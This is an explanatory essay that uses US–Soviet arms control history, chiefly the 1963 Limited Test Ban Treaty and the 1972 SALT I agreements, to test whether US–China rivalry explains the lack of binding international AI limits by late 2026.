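# US–Soviet arms control treaties as a test of the claim that US–China rivalry prevents binding AI limits

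## What is the race explanation, and how can Cold War treaties test it?

Many people say that the United States and China cannot agree to limit the most dangerous kinds of AI because they are rivals. The American–Soviet record on arms control is the obvious place to check whether rivalry has that effect. Arms control is agreed restraint between potential enemies on the testing, number, type or use of weapons. Its best-known examples come from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union threatened each other with nuclear destruction and still signed treaties that restricted nuclear tests, missile defences and several kinds of missile.

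In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines for AI, meaning capabilities, behaviours or uses that they would never permit. By early December 2026 governments had adopted no such line as a legal obligation, and this is what the race explanation tries to explain. Governments had issued declarations, but Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), for example, is a diplomatic statement and not a treaty. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November with an agreement to continue for two more years but no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). On 1 December EU ministers were still only proposing a global agreement on AI safety, according to Charter 97's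 *В ЕС предложили заключить глобальное соглашение о безопасности ИИ* (2026). The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, does create legal duties, but they concern human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it forbids no level of AI capability.

### The race explanation and its critics

The race explanation is the claim that US–China rivalry is the main reason no binding international AI limit existed by the end of 2026. Most of the prominent talk of a race comes from people who want to win it, and only some from people trying to explain a diplomatic failure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites President Trump's statement that whoever wins AI wins. It also cites the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 recommended a programme modelled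 on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes senators from both parties, with the Republican Ted Cruz speaking of the need to "beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell making much the same point.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closer to citing rivalry as a reason against shared rules. After Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation except the United States set the global standard. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports the remark and also reports that Washington and Beijing were considering official AI talks, which Bessent would lead.

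Such statements could explain why no treaty exists if each government believes that whoever builds the most capable AI first will gain a lasting advantage. A government that expects to win has no reason to accept a limit, even one that its rival would keep perfectly. A government that is unsure of winning, or that fears what the race might produce, could prefer a halt on both sides to a race. But if it stops and the other side cheats, the other side gains the advantage, so it keeps building too. Game theorists call this second situation a prisoner's dilemma. The difference matters for policy because better ways of catching cheats would help a government that fears cheating but would not give one that expects to win a reason to accept a limit.

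Several writers link the rivalry to the lack of an agreement limiting AI. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers, and sees "little sign" of an arms control agreement between them. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, written after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in 2024, dismisses as "absurd" the idea that either side would voluntarily restrain its development before the technology reached an obvious plateau. The director of a cyberspace governance institute at Fudan University puts the blame on Washington, arguing in Global Times in October 2026 that if it treats China's narrowing of the gap as a threat in itself, little room remains for cooperation on shared security. Global Times is a Communist Party newspaper, so it is unsurprising that the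 article blames Washington, but its causal claim resembles the American one.

Scholars have disputed the race framing for nearly a decade. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2017) looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, has since called the story of a race towards decisive advantage a dangerous fiction. He and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent, that the government has focused on spreading AI through the economy, and that there is no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They argue that the actual race to AGI is between American companies, which use fear of a Chinese AGI to argue against regulation. Transformer describes an early example from 2017, when Sam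 Altman of OpenAI reportedly warned US intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

Other critics object to the race metaphor itself. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* disputes the idea that AI competition has a single finish line and a single winner. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a specific weapon.

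These criticisms weaken the race explanation less than they seem to. The story of a race can be true even if companies profit from it. More importantly, a treaty between two states needs both to agree, so a government that believes it is in a race can prevent one even if the other government isn't racing. If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right about China, the explanation is reduced to the US government's belief in a race, but that belief could still prevent a treaty. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons pose a harder problem for the explanation. The Los Angeles Times reported that activists there accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and complained most about Russia. Military powers may want to avoid limits on a new weapon for reasons that have little to do with US–China rivalry.

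### The Cold War and its treaties

The Cold War was the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union, each with its allies, from the late 1940s until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. The two countries had fought Nazi Germany on the same side but fell out over the future of Europe, above all divided Germany. Each saw the other's political system as a danger to its own. They never fought an open war against each other, but they backed opposing sides in wars across Asia, Africa and Latin America and built nuclear arsenals large enough to destroy both countries. Only the United States had the bomb until 1949, but by about 1970 the Soviet Union had roughly matched it in long-range missiles. The two came closest to nuclear war in October 1962, after the Soviet Union placed nuclear missiles in Cuba. Relations warmed in the early 1970s, turned bitter again around the Soviet invasion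 of Afghanistan in 1979, and improved in the second half of the 1980s.

Three rounds of negotiation in that period produced the agreements most relevant here. The round that ended in 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), produced two of them.

| Agreement | Signed | Parties | What it limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | United States, Soviet Union and United Kingdom at first; many other states joined | Banned nuclear test explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water; underground tests stayed legal |
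| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, part of SALT I | May 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | Banned nationwide defences against long-range missiles; allowed each side two small defended areas, later one |
| Interim Agreement, part of SALT I | May 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | Froze for five years the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and on submarines |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | December 1987 | United States, Soviet Union | Eliminated both sides' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres |

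Arms control does not require the parties to like or trust each other. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) traces its theoretical basis, that war is not a zero-sum game, to the economist Thomas Schelling. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so there is nothing to negotiate. But two nuclear powers would both lose from a war that neither wanted, so each can gain from a bargain that makes such a war less likely.

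A binding limit is a restriction that states accept as a legal obligation, even if they can later withdraw from it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that the ABM Treaty let a party withdraw if it disclosed the extraordinary events behind its decision. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002 and from the INF Treaty in 2019. Finke's model of an AI limit is a ceiling on training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train an AI system. Such a ceiling would be binding if governments wrote it into a treaty, but not if a company voluntarily pledged to follow it.

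Confidence-building measures reduce misunderstanding but leave each side free to build what it likes. The classic example is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to set up in June 1963. It let leaders communicate in a crisis but restricted no weapons. Much of what people propose for the United States and China belongs in this category, including the incident reports and emergency communication channels that the Fudan scholar recommends in Global Times. These steps may be worth having, but the race explanation is about binding limits, so the presence or absence of an AI hotline would neither refute nor confirm it.

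Verification is the gathering and judging of evidence on whether the other side is keeping an agreement. During the Cold War, the two governments did much of this from outside each other's territory, using their own satellites, radar, and seismometers that detect underground explosions. The treaties called these tools "national technical means". Some activities can't be detected from outside, so a state may also want on-site inspection, in which its inspectors visit places where limited or banned activity could occur. On-site inspection reveals more than a satellite does, but it is much harder to accept because inspectors checking compliance may also learn secrets.

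### Three versions of the claim

People who blame rivalry for the lack of binding AI limits can mean different things, and the Cold War treaties count more strongly against some of these explanations than others.

The simple version of the race explanation is that rivalry alone prevents binding limits, because two states that regard each other as enemies will not give up a capability that matters to either of them. This claim allows no exceptions, so a single treaty between bitter rivals refutes it. The rivalry must still have been bitter when they signed, and the treaty must have restrained something that at least one of them would otherwise have done, since a ban on weapons that nobody wanted would prove very little.

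Someone who holds the simple version can weaken it to say that rivalry usually prevents limits. A few treaties in more than forty years of hostility are compatible with that claim, and show only that such limits are possible. The same person could also argue that the American–Soviet rivalry was different in kind from the American–Chinese one. That may well be true, but they would have to name the difference and explain why it matters, and they would then be defending another version of the claim.

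The conditional version holds that rivalry prevents binding limits unless particular conditions are present. The literature suggests several candidates. One is parity, or rough equality in whatever is being limited, so that a freeze leaves neither side clearly behind. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, notes that the 1972 freeze on launchers came at approximate parity. Another is fear. Finke suggests that states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. A third is workable verification. Cameron adds a less familiar condition, a shared interest in restraining third parties. In his account, Washington and Moscow used the treaties partly to contain threats to their joint dominance, such as a nuclear-armed West Germany and the spread of the bomb to other states.

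A list of successes cannot show which of these conditions mattered, because a condition present at every signing might also have been present at every failure. In 1963, for example, fear of nuclear war was fresh in both capitals, and the two governments banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but not underground. Fear may have been necessary for either ban, but it cannot by itself explain why only one succeeded. A natural place to look for the difference is whether each side could detect the other's underground tests. The same reasoning applies to 1972, when the two sides froze the number of launchers but left other things unrestricted. Cameron recounts Schelling's 1985 complaint that negotiators had neglected destabilising developments such as accuracy, speed of delivery and the number of warheads per target. Comparisons within one rivalry are useful because the two states, and often their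 leaders, stay the same. But there are few such comparisons, and several conditions often changed together, so they are better at eliminating an explanation than at proving one.

On the corrosive version, rivalry itself removes the conditions for a limit. Hostile states resist inspectors because they have secrets to keep, and parity never lasts because each side tries to get ahead. The Fudan scholar describes a loop in which American restrictions push China to strengthen its own capacity, Washington sees the result as a new threat, and it imposes further restrictions. Talk of a race may have a similar effect. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan in 2025. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made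 life very hard for people in China who argued for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it is the kind of evidence that would support the corrosive version.

A treaty between rivals does not refute the corrosive version, because its defenders can answer that the conditions for a treaty returned only after the rivalry had eased. The test is therefore whether those conditions appeared while hostility was still intense or only after it had faded. For AI, the corresponding question is whether rivalry is the reason each missing condition is absent. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. If the missing condition is a sufficiently frightening event, or a technical method for checking what happens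 inside a data centre, then friendlier relations between Washington and Beijing would not supply it, and rivalry would not explain its absence.

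## How did the two sides agree a nuclear test ban within a year of the Cuban missile crisis?

The Limited Test Ban Treaty was negotiated in ten days in July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. It went quickly partly because the two governments had been arguing about nuclear tests since the mid-1950s, and the American and British negotiators in Moscow worked from a draft that was almost a year old. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) collects 65 declassified American documents that trace the argument. The two sides disagreed mostly about inspectors, and the treaty became possible when they settled for a ban that didn't require them.

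### Fallout and the first talks

At the end of February 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, in the Pacific. Its yield was 15 megatons, rather than the expected 8 (8 million tons of TNT). Radioactive dust, or fallout, contaminated about 5,000 square miles at hazardous levels and reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, one of whom died. Testing continued. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, although its own studies raised questions about radioactive strontium in food.

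As protest against the tests spread around the world, President Eisenhower saw an opportunity. He told his National Security Council in May 1954 that accepting a pause in testing would put the Russians "on the spot", since everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and senior Pentagon officials resisted because they thought testing kept the United States ahead. The Soviet Union had been calling for a ban since the mid-1950s, and State Department analysts suspected that it wanted an easy way to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

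In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests and challenged the United States and Britain to do the same. The three leaders agreed to let scientists first study whether anyone could police a ban. At the Conference of Experts in Geneva that summer, delegates from both blocs examined how to detect explosions by air sampling, sound, ground tremors and electromagnetic signals. They concluded that about 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Their report was vague about who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified an inspection.

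The experts' report on detecting nuclear tests encouraged Eisenhower enough that he offered a one-year halt to testing the day after they finished. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union rushed through a last round of tests in September and October and then stopped. Talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958. No treaty required the moratorium, but it lasted almost three years.

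### Earthquakes, caverns and inspectors

Underground tests were the difficulty from the start. A contained underground explosion leaves its radioactive debris in the rock, so the main sign of it at a distance is a tremor, which an earthquake can also cause. Seismologists in the 1950s could often tell explosions from earthquakes when the tremor was strong, but often couldn't when it was weak. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the site of any suspicious event. The Soviet Union at first insisted on what amounted to a veto over each visit.

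The American position hardened in January 1959, when the White House's scientific advisers announced that new data had revealed many more earthquakes that seismometers alone could not distinguish from tests. The Soviet delegates called this a diversion and refused to reopen the Geneva findings. They were right to doubt the numbers. According to Burr and Montford, the Air Force office behind the analysis had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, and its work was so secret that the error took several years to come to light. In the meantime, the error made a ban look harder to verify. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that, to have any real chance of catching a series of tests below five kilotons, inspectors would have to investigate about 1,715 Soviet tremors a year.

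Opponents of a ban also argued that a cheat could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, an idea worked out by Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes its surroundings and sends out a strong shock. If the same bomb is set off in the middle of a large enough cavern, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the walls and presses on them much more gently. The rock then flexes instead of shattering, and far less of the energy turns into seismic waves. In theory, this technique, called cavity decoupling, could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 200, so that a 100-kiloton test would look like one of half a kiloton and disappear among the small earthquakes.

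Digging the hole looked difficult. Robert Bacher, a Caltech physicist who reviewed the problem for the government, reported that a 10-kiloton explosion would need a cavity of about a million cubic metres, equivalent to a sphere roughly 125 metres across. A 100-kiloton test would need about ten times the volume. Bacher doubted that anyone would do it, and one of the State Department's outside advisers thought the difficulties of construction "almost insurmountable". But even Hans Bethe, a leading scientific supporter of a ban, confirmed Latter's theory.

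Edward Teller, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, had been arguing since 1958 that the Soviets could hide underground tests, and he wanted any treaty to allow them. Decoupling, which muffles the seismic signal of a test, gave people with his view a strong argument because more inspections would not solve the problem. Inspectors go where instruments have recorded something unusual, and a well-muffled test might not produce such a recording. After the briefing in July 1959, Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

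Supporters of a ban reasonably replied that a treaty only had to make cheating risky enough to deter the other side, even if some tests went undetected. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, was willing to accept an "imperfect" system for this reason, while conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted a watertight one. The number of inspections the United States needed depended heavily on which standard one applied, and American officials never agreed among themselves on which to use.

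In early 1960 the two sides came fairly close to a test ban. Washington proposed to ban only underground tests that produced a tremor above magnitude 4.75, equivalent to about 20 kilotons. Moscow accepted on condition that everyone also paused smaller tests while scientists worked jointly on detecting them. The leaders were due to settle the remaining issues, the length of the pause and the number of inspections, at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit collapsed.

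### The moratorium ends

By the summer of 1961 the two governments were in a crisis over West Berlin, and soldiers and weapons scientists on both sides wanted to test again. The Soviet Union resumed first, announcing its decision at the end of August and exploding a bomb on 1 September. American acoustic sensors detected the blast almost at once. Two days later Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests that each country would check with its own instruments. Khrushchev rejected the proposal. After the third Soviet explosion Kennedy ordered underground tests, later saying, "What choice did we have? They had spit in our eye three times."

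In October 1961 the Soviet Union set off a 50-megaton bomb, the largest in history. The United States returned to atmospheric testing in the Pacific the following April. Together, the two countries exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

Negotiations continued, and on 27 August 1962 the Americans and British offered Moscow a choice of two draft treaties. One banned all tests and provided for inspection, while the other banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground. The Soviets rejected both, less than two months before the missile crisis. In November 1961 they had proposed a ban in the same three environments and an indefinite pause in underground tests, without inspectors, and the West had refused. Moscow objected to the partial ban because it left the Americans free to test underground, while Washington objected to a pause it could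 not check.

### From Cuba to the Moscow talks

The missile crisis of October 1962 brought both leaders back to the subject. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official digest of State Department records, Khrushchev asked in the messages that ended the crisis to continue exchanging views on banning nuclear weapons, and Kennedy hoped for "real progress". On 19 December Khrushchev wrote that he would accept two or three on-site inspections a year. In a reply that the White House released the next month, Kennedy (1963) welcomed his acceptance of the principle of on-site inspection and called such inspections essential.

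But Khrushchev thought he was accepting an American offer. After talking with the US negotiator Arthur Dean, Soviet diplomats believed that Washington would settle for two to four inspections. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, and his aide backed him up. Khrushchev must have seen the correction as a new, higher demand. Washington later lowered its public demand to seven, and the dispute over three inspections or seven became the best-known reason why the two sides failed to agree a comprehensive ban.

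| Date | Inspections a year that Washington wanted | Inspections a year that Moscow would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | About 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | No new offer |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Spring 1963 | 7 | 3 at most |
| 15 July 1963 | None, for a ban that exempted underground tests | None |

The two governments could not agree on a number of inspections between three and seven, although Kennedy was privately willing to take six or even five. Khrushchev told the British ambassador in March 1963 that he would not add "a single one", and that the scientists who wanted inspections were helping to bring spies into the country. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on Llewellyn Thompson's last talks as American ambassador in Moscow records his judgment in July 1962 that Khrushchev was "obsessed" with the idea that the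 Americans wanted to locate his missiles. In his memoirs Khrushchev wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. His suspicion of spying had some basis, since Eisenhower had valued inspection as a way of getting "qualified observers" into Soviet society.

Even agreement on five inspections would probably not have produced a treaty. The two sides had not settled how an inspection would work, and Burr and Montford think other obstacles would have stopped them. One was opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services. They held that a comprehensive ban was incompatible with national security unless it allowed tests too small to detect and included adequate on-site checks, according to the Office of the Historian's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16*. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, disagreed because he thought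 unrestricted testing by all countries was more dangerous for the United States than some undetected Soviet cheating.

The comprehensive ban failed because seismology could not remove the need for inspectors, and the rivalry made inspectors hard to accept. Better instruments could have reduced the number of visits, and by 1962 American research had shown that small Soviet earthquakes were a less serious problem than officials had feared. But Kennedy's advisers still wanted visits as a deterrent, and the Soviets took the same research as proof that visits were unnecessary.

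In April 1963 Kennedy and Macmillan proposed sending senior envoys to Moscow, and Khrushchev accepted, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. Kennedy announced the talks on 10 June in a speech at American University. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitudes to the Soviet Union and promised not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and Khrushchev called it the best by any president since Roosevelt. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link, because the leaders' messages during the missile crisis had taken hours to arrive.

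Khrushchev made the decisive concession in a speech in East Berlin on 2 July. He again accused the West of using inspection as a cover for spying, then called for a ban limited to tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans. According to Burr and Montford, he had rejected such a ban "out of hand" until late spring. He also asked for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact.

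The talks opened on 15 July. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, said that their governments would prefer to ban all tests. Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three inspections he had offered before. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the meeting quotes Harriman's report that there was "obviously no use arguing". The envoys accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water as a first step. Khrushchev compared their suggested safeguards against espionage to a cat's promise not to eat the mice.

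The Americans secured a right to withdraw by giving up a clause that would have allowed peaceful nuclear explosions. Harriman, with Chinese tests in mind, wanted the withdrawal clause to mention nuclear explosions, but Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko refused. They settled on "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty. The communiqué left the non-aggression pact for later discussion. The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July, and the three foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on 5 August.

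### How a partial ban removed the need for inspectors

Each kind of test the treaty banned can be detected from a distance. An explosion in the air throws up radioactive debris that the wind carries across borders, where aircraft can collect it on filters. It also sends out low-frequency sound that travels thousands of kilometres. Water carries sound even better, so hydrophones can detect an underwater explosion across an ocean. Space was the hardest of the three environments to monitor in 1963, and American officials were planning satellites to do it. None of this monitoring required entering Soviet territory, and the treaty contains no inspection provisions.

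Detection was not perfect, but a state can accept some undetected violations if the violator gains little from them. In *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*, published by the Office of the Historian, the Joint Chiefs expected the Soviets to test secretly whenever it was reasonably safe. They judged that secret tests in the air or under water ran a "fairly high" risk of discovery, depending on their size, and that tests in space would be difficult and expensive. More importantly, they thought that whatever the Soviets learned by cheating would be a minor factor in the overall military balance.

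Exempting underground tests also removed the opponents' best technical argument, that a country could hide such tests by decoupling, which means muffling the explosion in a cavern. Hiding underground tests did not matter under the new treaty because it allowed them, but Edward Teller still attacked the treaty.

### The Joint Chiefs, the Senate and the nuclear balance

Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, and open opposition from the Joint Chiefs would probably have sunk the treaty. In April 1963 they had argued that only energetic testing in all environments could achieve or maintain American superiority. By August they were willing to back a partial ban on four conditions, usually called the safeguards: an aggressive programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, facilities ready to resume atmospheric testing at short notice, and better monitoring of foreign tests.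 Kennedy's adviser Carl Kaysen later called this a "high price". Keeping ships, aircraft and staff on standby for atmospheric tests alone cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion by the time Congress ended the programme in 1993.

The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October.

The United States had far more nuclear warheads than the Soviet Union when it signed the treaty. The US government later put its 1963 stockpile at about 28,000 warheads, and outside estimates put the Soviet stockpile at roughly 4,000. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff considered their country "clearly ahead" in its ability to wage strategic nuclear war. This counts against the view that rivals can agree only when they are equal. But the treaty did not limit warheads, so the Soviet Union could sign it and still build more to catch up.

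The treaty limited testing, where the Chiefs thought the two sides were much more evenly matched. They thought the Soviets were ahead in very powerful bombs, about level in the middle range, and somewhat behind in small ones. They expected that underground tests would let the Soviets catch up in small weapons, while the ban would keep the United States from catching up in the largest. They could accept this because they had never considered such large bombs very important. McNamara gave the West German chancellor a more favorable account, saying that the treaty preserved a technological lead the Soviets could never close. Each side had a lead to protect in some type of weapon, which may have made it easier to agree to the ban.

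### France and China stay out

Kennedy tried to persuade France to join by offering to explore alternatives that would make its atmospheric tests unnecessary. President de Gaulle refused, arguing that foreign help would come with conditions on how France could use its weapons. China regarded the treaty as superpower hypocrisy. It exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and carried out 22 more atmospheric tests up to 1980, while France carried out 50 in the South Pacific. The treaty worked between its main parties without France and China. Neither country could yet threaten the American or Soviet position, and the withdrawal clause allowed parties to leave if that changed.

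### Which causes mattered most?

Fear after the missile crisis is the most familiar explanation, but it seems to have helped restart the talks more than it shaped their result. The crisis made both leaders more interested in a deal, and they kept writing to each other when their negotiators were stuck. But fear did not close the gap over inspections, and officials in Washington were pessimistic about the talks in April 1963, six months after the crisis. The Soviets had also been looking at a draft of much the same treaty before the crisis began.

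Anxiety about fallout explains why the test ban was partial better than it explains why the two sides agreed it in 1963. People had worried about fallout since 1954, through years of failed negotiation. Fallout comes mainly from tests above ground, so a ban that exempted underground tests could satisfy much of the public without settling the argument over how to tell those tests from earthquakes. Khrushchev believed that a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water would meet the demands of world opinion. Kennedy worried about the fallout itself as well as the politics. According to the official record of a meeting in April 1962, everyone but the president seemed to think that radiation in milk was "no real problem".

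The Soviet quarrel with China is probably the main reason Khrushchev changed his mind when he did. His dispute with Mao Zedong was reaching a crisis that summer, and a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow attacking Soviet policy at almost the same time as Harriman was negotiating. Harriman concluded that Khrushchev wanted to get as many countries as possible to sign and leave China isolated. Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador at a reception that the treaty would be a way to call Beijing to account when it tested a bomb. Both accounts of Soviet motives come from American sources and should be treated with some caution. When Harriman hinted at joint action against the Chinese programme, Khrushchev was unresponsive and said that a nuclear-armed China would be more restrained.

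Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was a central aim for Kennedy, and China worried him most. A partial ban could do little to help. The CIA had judged that a country could build a crude bomb of the Hiroshima type without testing, according to documents published by the National Security Archive, and a country that did need to test could do so underground. Some of Kennedy's advisers had these doubts but still thought the ban worth trying. The Joint Chiefs were more interested in the split between Moscow and Beijing. They wrote that if the treaty deepened the split, that would make up for its technical disadvantages. The Soviets worried about West Germany much as Kennedy worried about China. The safeguards explain why the Senate later approved the treaty, but not why Khrushchev offered it.

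The thaw of June 1963 gives some support to the corrosive version of the race explanation, which says that rivals can agree only once their hostility has eased. Khrushchev had refused similar offers in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but accepted this one within weeks of a conciliatory speech. However, the better mood did not make him more willing to admit inspectors. He had offered two or three inspections in the tense months after the missile crisis, and withdrew that offer at the friendliest point in the negotiations.

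## Why did they limit long-range missiles and missile defences in 1972?

The Limited Test Ban Treaty did not limit how many nuclear weapons the United States and the Soviet Union could build. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), the land-based missiles that each side could fire at the other's homeland. Both governments were also developing anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which use radars and interceptor missiles to destroy warheads in flight.

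On 26 May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the two SALT I agreements in Moscow: the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences and had no end date, and the five-year Interim Agreement on missile launchers. The two subjects are linked because one side's defences affect how many missiles the other side thinks it needs.

### How missile defences encourage more missiles

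Each superpower tried to deter a surprise attack by making sure it could strike back afterwards. An attacker would aim first at the victim's missiles, so the victim would have to retaliate with whatever survived. A missile defence far too weak to stop a full-scale attack might still stop much of this weakened retaliation. A country that sees its rival building such a defence therefore has a reason to build more missiles.

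An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Country A has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each and expects a surprise attack by Country B to destroy 80 per cent of them. If B has no defence, the 200 missiles A has left to retaliate with all reach their targets. Now suppose B has 400 interceptors, each with a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target. B can fire two at each of the 200 warheads. Each warhead then has a one-in-four chance of surviving, so only about 50 get through. But if A attacks first with all 1,000 missiles, B can fire at no more than 400 of the warheads and destroys about 200, so about 800 get through.

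| Country A's attack (illustration) | Warheads fired | Warheads that get past 400 interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise attack with all 1,000 missiles | 1,000 | 800 |
| Retaliation with the 200 missiles that survive | 200 | 50 |
| Retaliation after A doubles its force to 2,000, of which 400 survive | 400 | 200 |
| Retaliation after A puts three warheads on each of its 1,000 missiles, of which 200 survive | 600 | 400 |

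To get 200 retaliating warheads through again, A has to build another 1,000 missiles, and B will probably see those as a threat and respond. The interceptors also make a crisis more dangerous. Without them, A could land five times as many warheads by firing first as by waiting, and with them that rises to sixteen times as many.

If B agrees not to build the interceptors, A can accept a limit of 1,000 missiles. Real defences would have had to cope with decoys and with attacks on their radars, so the exact numbers mean little. But both governments accepted the reasoning, at least on paper. They agreed in the preamble to the 1972 ABM Treaty, which the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library reproduces, that limits on missile defences "would be a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms".

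Interceptors that protect only missile silos help a country's missiles survive an attack. This strengthens its ability to retaliate but does not shield its people from retaliation. But a government can later extend such a system to protect people too, and many American defence officials hoped to do so.

### From first proposals to deadlock

The United States proposed a verified freeze on strategic weapons in January 1964, without success. By 1966 the Soviet Union had begun to deploy an anti-ballistic missile system around Moscow. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) explains that President Johnson wanted to avoid an expensive race in missile defences during the Vietnam War, but feared that conservatives would punish him if he held back alone. He therefore sought a treaty. Meanwhile, in September 1967, his administration announced a "thin" American system, which it justified mainly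 as protection against China.

Johnson announced on 1 July 1968 that Moscow had agreed to talks, but the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia on 20 August and the talks did not take place. On 20 January 1969, the day Nixon took office, the Soviet Foreign Ministry said it was willing to try again. Delegations met in Helsinki that November and then alternated between Helsinki and Vienna for two and a half years.

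The two sides had trouble agreeing which weapons to count. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, an account on the Federation of American Scientists' website, the Soviet delegates wanted to count any weapon that could reach the other side's territory. That would have covered American bombers in Europe and on aircraft carriers but left out Soviet intermediate-range missiles aimed at Western Europe. The Americans refused because accepting would have undercut their promises to defend their allies.

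The longer deadlock was over whether to limit offence and defence together. The Soviets wanted to limit missile defences first and missiles later. The Soviet Union was then deploying about 200 new ICBMs a year, while the United States had not added to its missile force since 1967. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, thought the American ABM programme was their main means of getting the Soviets to stop. If they gave it up in a separate treaty, they would have little left to trade.

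### The back channel and the war in Vietnam

Nixon and Kissinger broke the deadlock by secretly bypassing their own negotiators. Garrity and Mahan reconstruct the episode from Nixon's secret White House tapes in *Nixon and Arms Control*. On 9 January 1971 Kissinger went to the Soviet embassy and told Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin that the United States would accept an ABM agreement if the Soviet Union started no new ICBM launchers while the two sides negotiated further limits. Dobrynin reported in February that the Politburo agreed in principle.

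The secretary of state, the defence secretary and the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, knew nothing about this channel, which caused confusion. According to a transcript published by the Office of the Historian, Kissinger complained to Dobrynin on 11 May that the head of the Soviet delegation in Vienna was accepting one of Kissinger's proposals in talks with Smith, who had never heard of it.

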